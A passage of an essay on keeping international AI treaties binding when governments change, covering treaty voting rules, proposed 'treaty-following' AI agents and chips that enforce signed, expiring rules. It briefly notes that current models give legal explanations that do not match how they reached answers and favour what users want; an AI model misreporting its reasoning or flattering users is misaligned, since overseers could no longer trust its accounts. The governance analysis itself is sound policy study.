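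Requiring unanimity would stop a new government from rewriting the treaty alone. But if a council had only two members and both had to agree to lower a threshold, a hostile American government could keep the threshold where it was. As developers learned to do more with less computation, the threshold would restrain them less each year, so the United States could weaken the treaty without withdrawing. Review meetings would not solve this, because a government can attend and refuse to agree to anything.

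The Montreal Protocol offers a better model. Two thirds of its members can vote to speed up cuts in chemicals that the treaty already covers, as long as they include most of the developing countries and most of the others. The change then binds every member without new ratifications, although in practice members have decided by consensus. Under such a rule, a hostile government would have to leave the treaty openly to escape a tighter limit. The United States and China might not accept a rule that let smaller countries outvote them on AI.

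### Could machines keep the promise?

Some researchers hope that technology could make governments keep their commitments. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that countries build AI agents that follow their government's orders except when an order would breach a particular treaty. Before acting, the agent would look for treaty provisions that might apply, interpret them, and estimate the chance of a breach, refusing if the chance was too high. The article suggests that countries could use such agents to make "nearly irrevocable" commitments, such as a promise to share the benefits of advanced AI.

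Today's models are not reliable enough for this. They can give a plausible legal explanation that does not match how they reached their answer, and they tend to favour what their user wants. Other governments would also need a way to check which agents a country was using.

A new government could replace its treaty-following agents with different ones. The article argues that states should be legally responsible for their agents partly because they can switch them off at any time, and a state that can switch off an agent can also replace it. The article considers requiring treaty-following agents to ensure that later models follow the treaty too, but warns that this could give them dangerous amounts of power. Even an agent that worked perfectly would presumably accept a lawful withdrawal, since the treaty would allow one. Such agents would not stop a government from leaving, though they could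 make it harder for the government to cheat before it left.

Chips are harder to replace than software. Aarne and Petrie describe AI chips with a tamper-resistant processor that enforces agreed rules, for example by blocking the training of models above a certain size until they pass safety checks. Changing the rules would require cryptographic signatures from all or most of the participating governments, so a new president could not change them alone. Each version of the rules would expire, perhaps after three months, and chips without a newer version would lock or fall back to basic functions. To stop one government from shutting down everyone's chips, a majority could extend the existing rules.

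A hostile government could still refuse to sign stricter rules. It could also start making chips without the mechanism again, but even the United States would need foreign suppliers, and the delay would give other countries a chance to react. Of the options here, the mechanism offers the strongest protection against a change of government, but the technology is still only a proposal, and existing chips without it would have to be tracked or replaced.

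Chips could also keep enforcing rules after a country had lawfully withdrawn, because its former partners would still hold some of the keys. A newly elected government could then complete the notice period and still be unable to use its country's computers as it chose. Governments could prevent this by agreeing in advance to release a departing member's chips once its notice period ended, though each would have to trust the others to do so.

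Aarne and Petrie doubt that the hardest arrangement to leave is always the most stable. If one government secretly learned to defeat the controls on its own chips, it could block any repair while everyone else remained bound. They think an agreement that only verifies what chips are doing would probably be more stable. Any government could abandon it quickly, but the others could respond just as quickly, so leaving first would bring less advantage.
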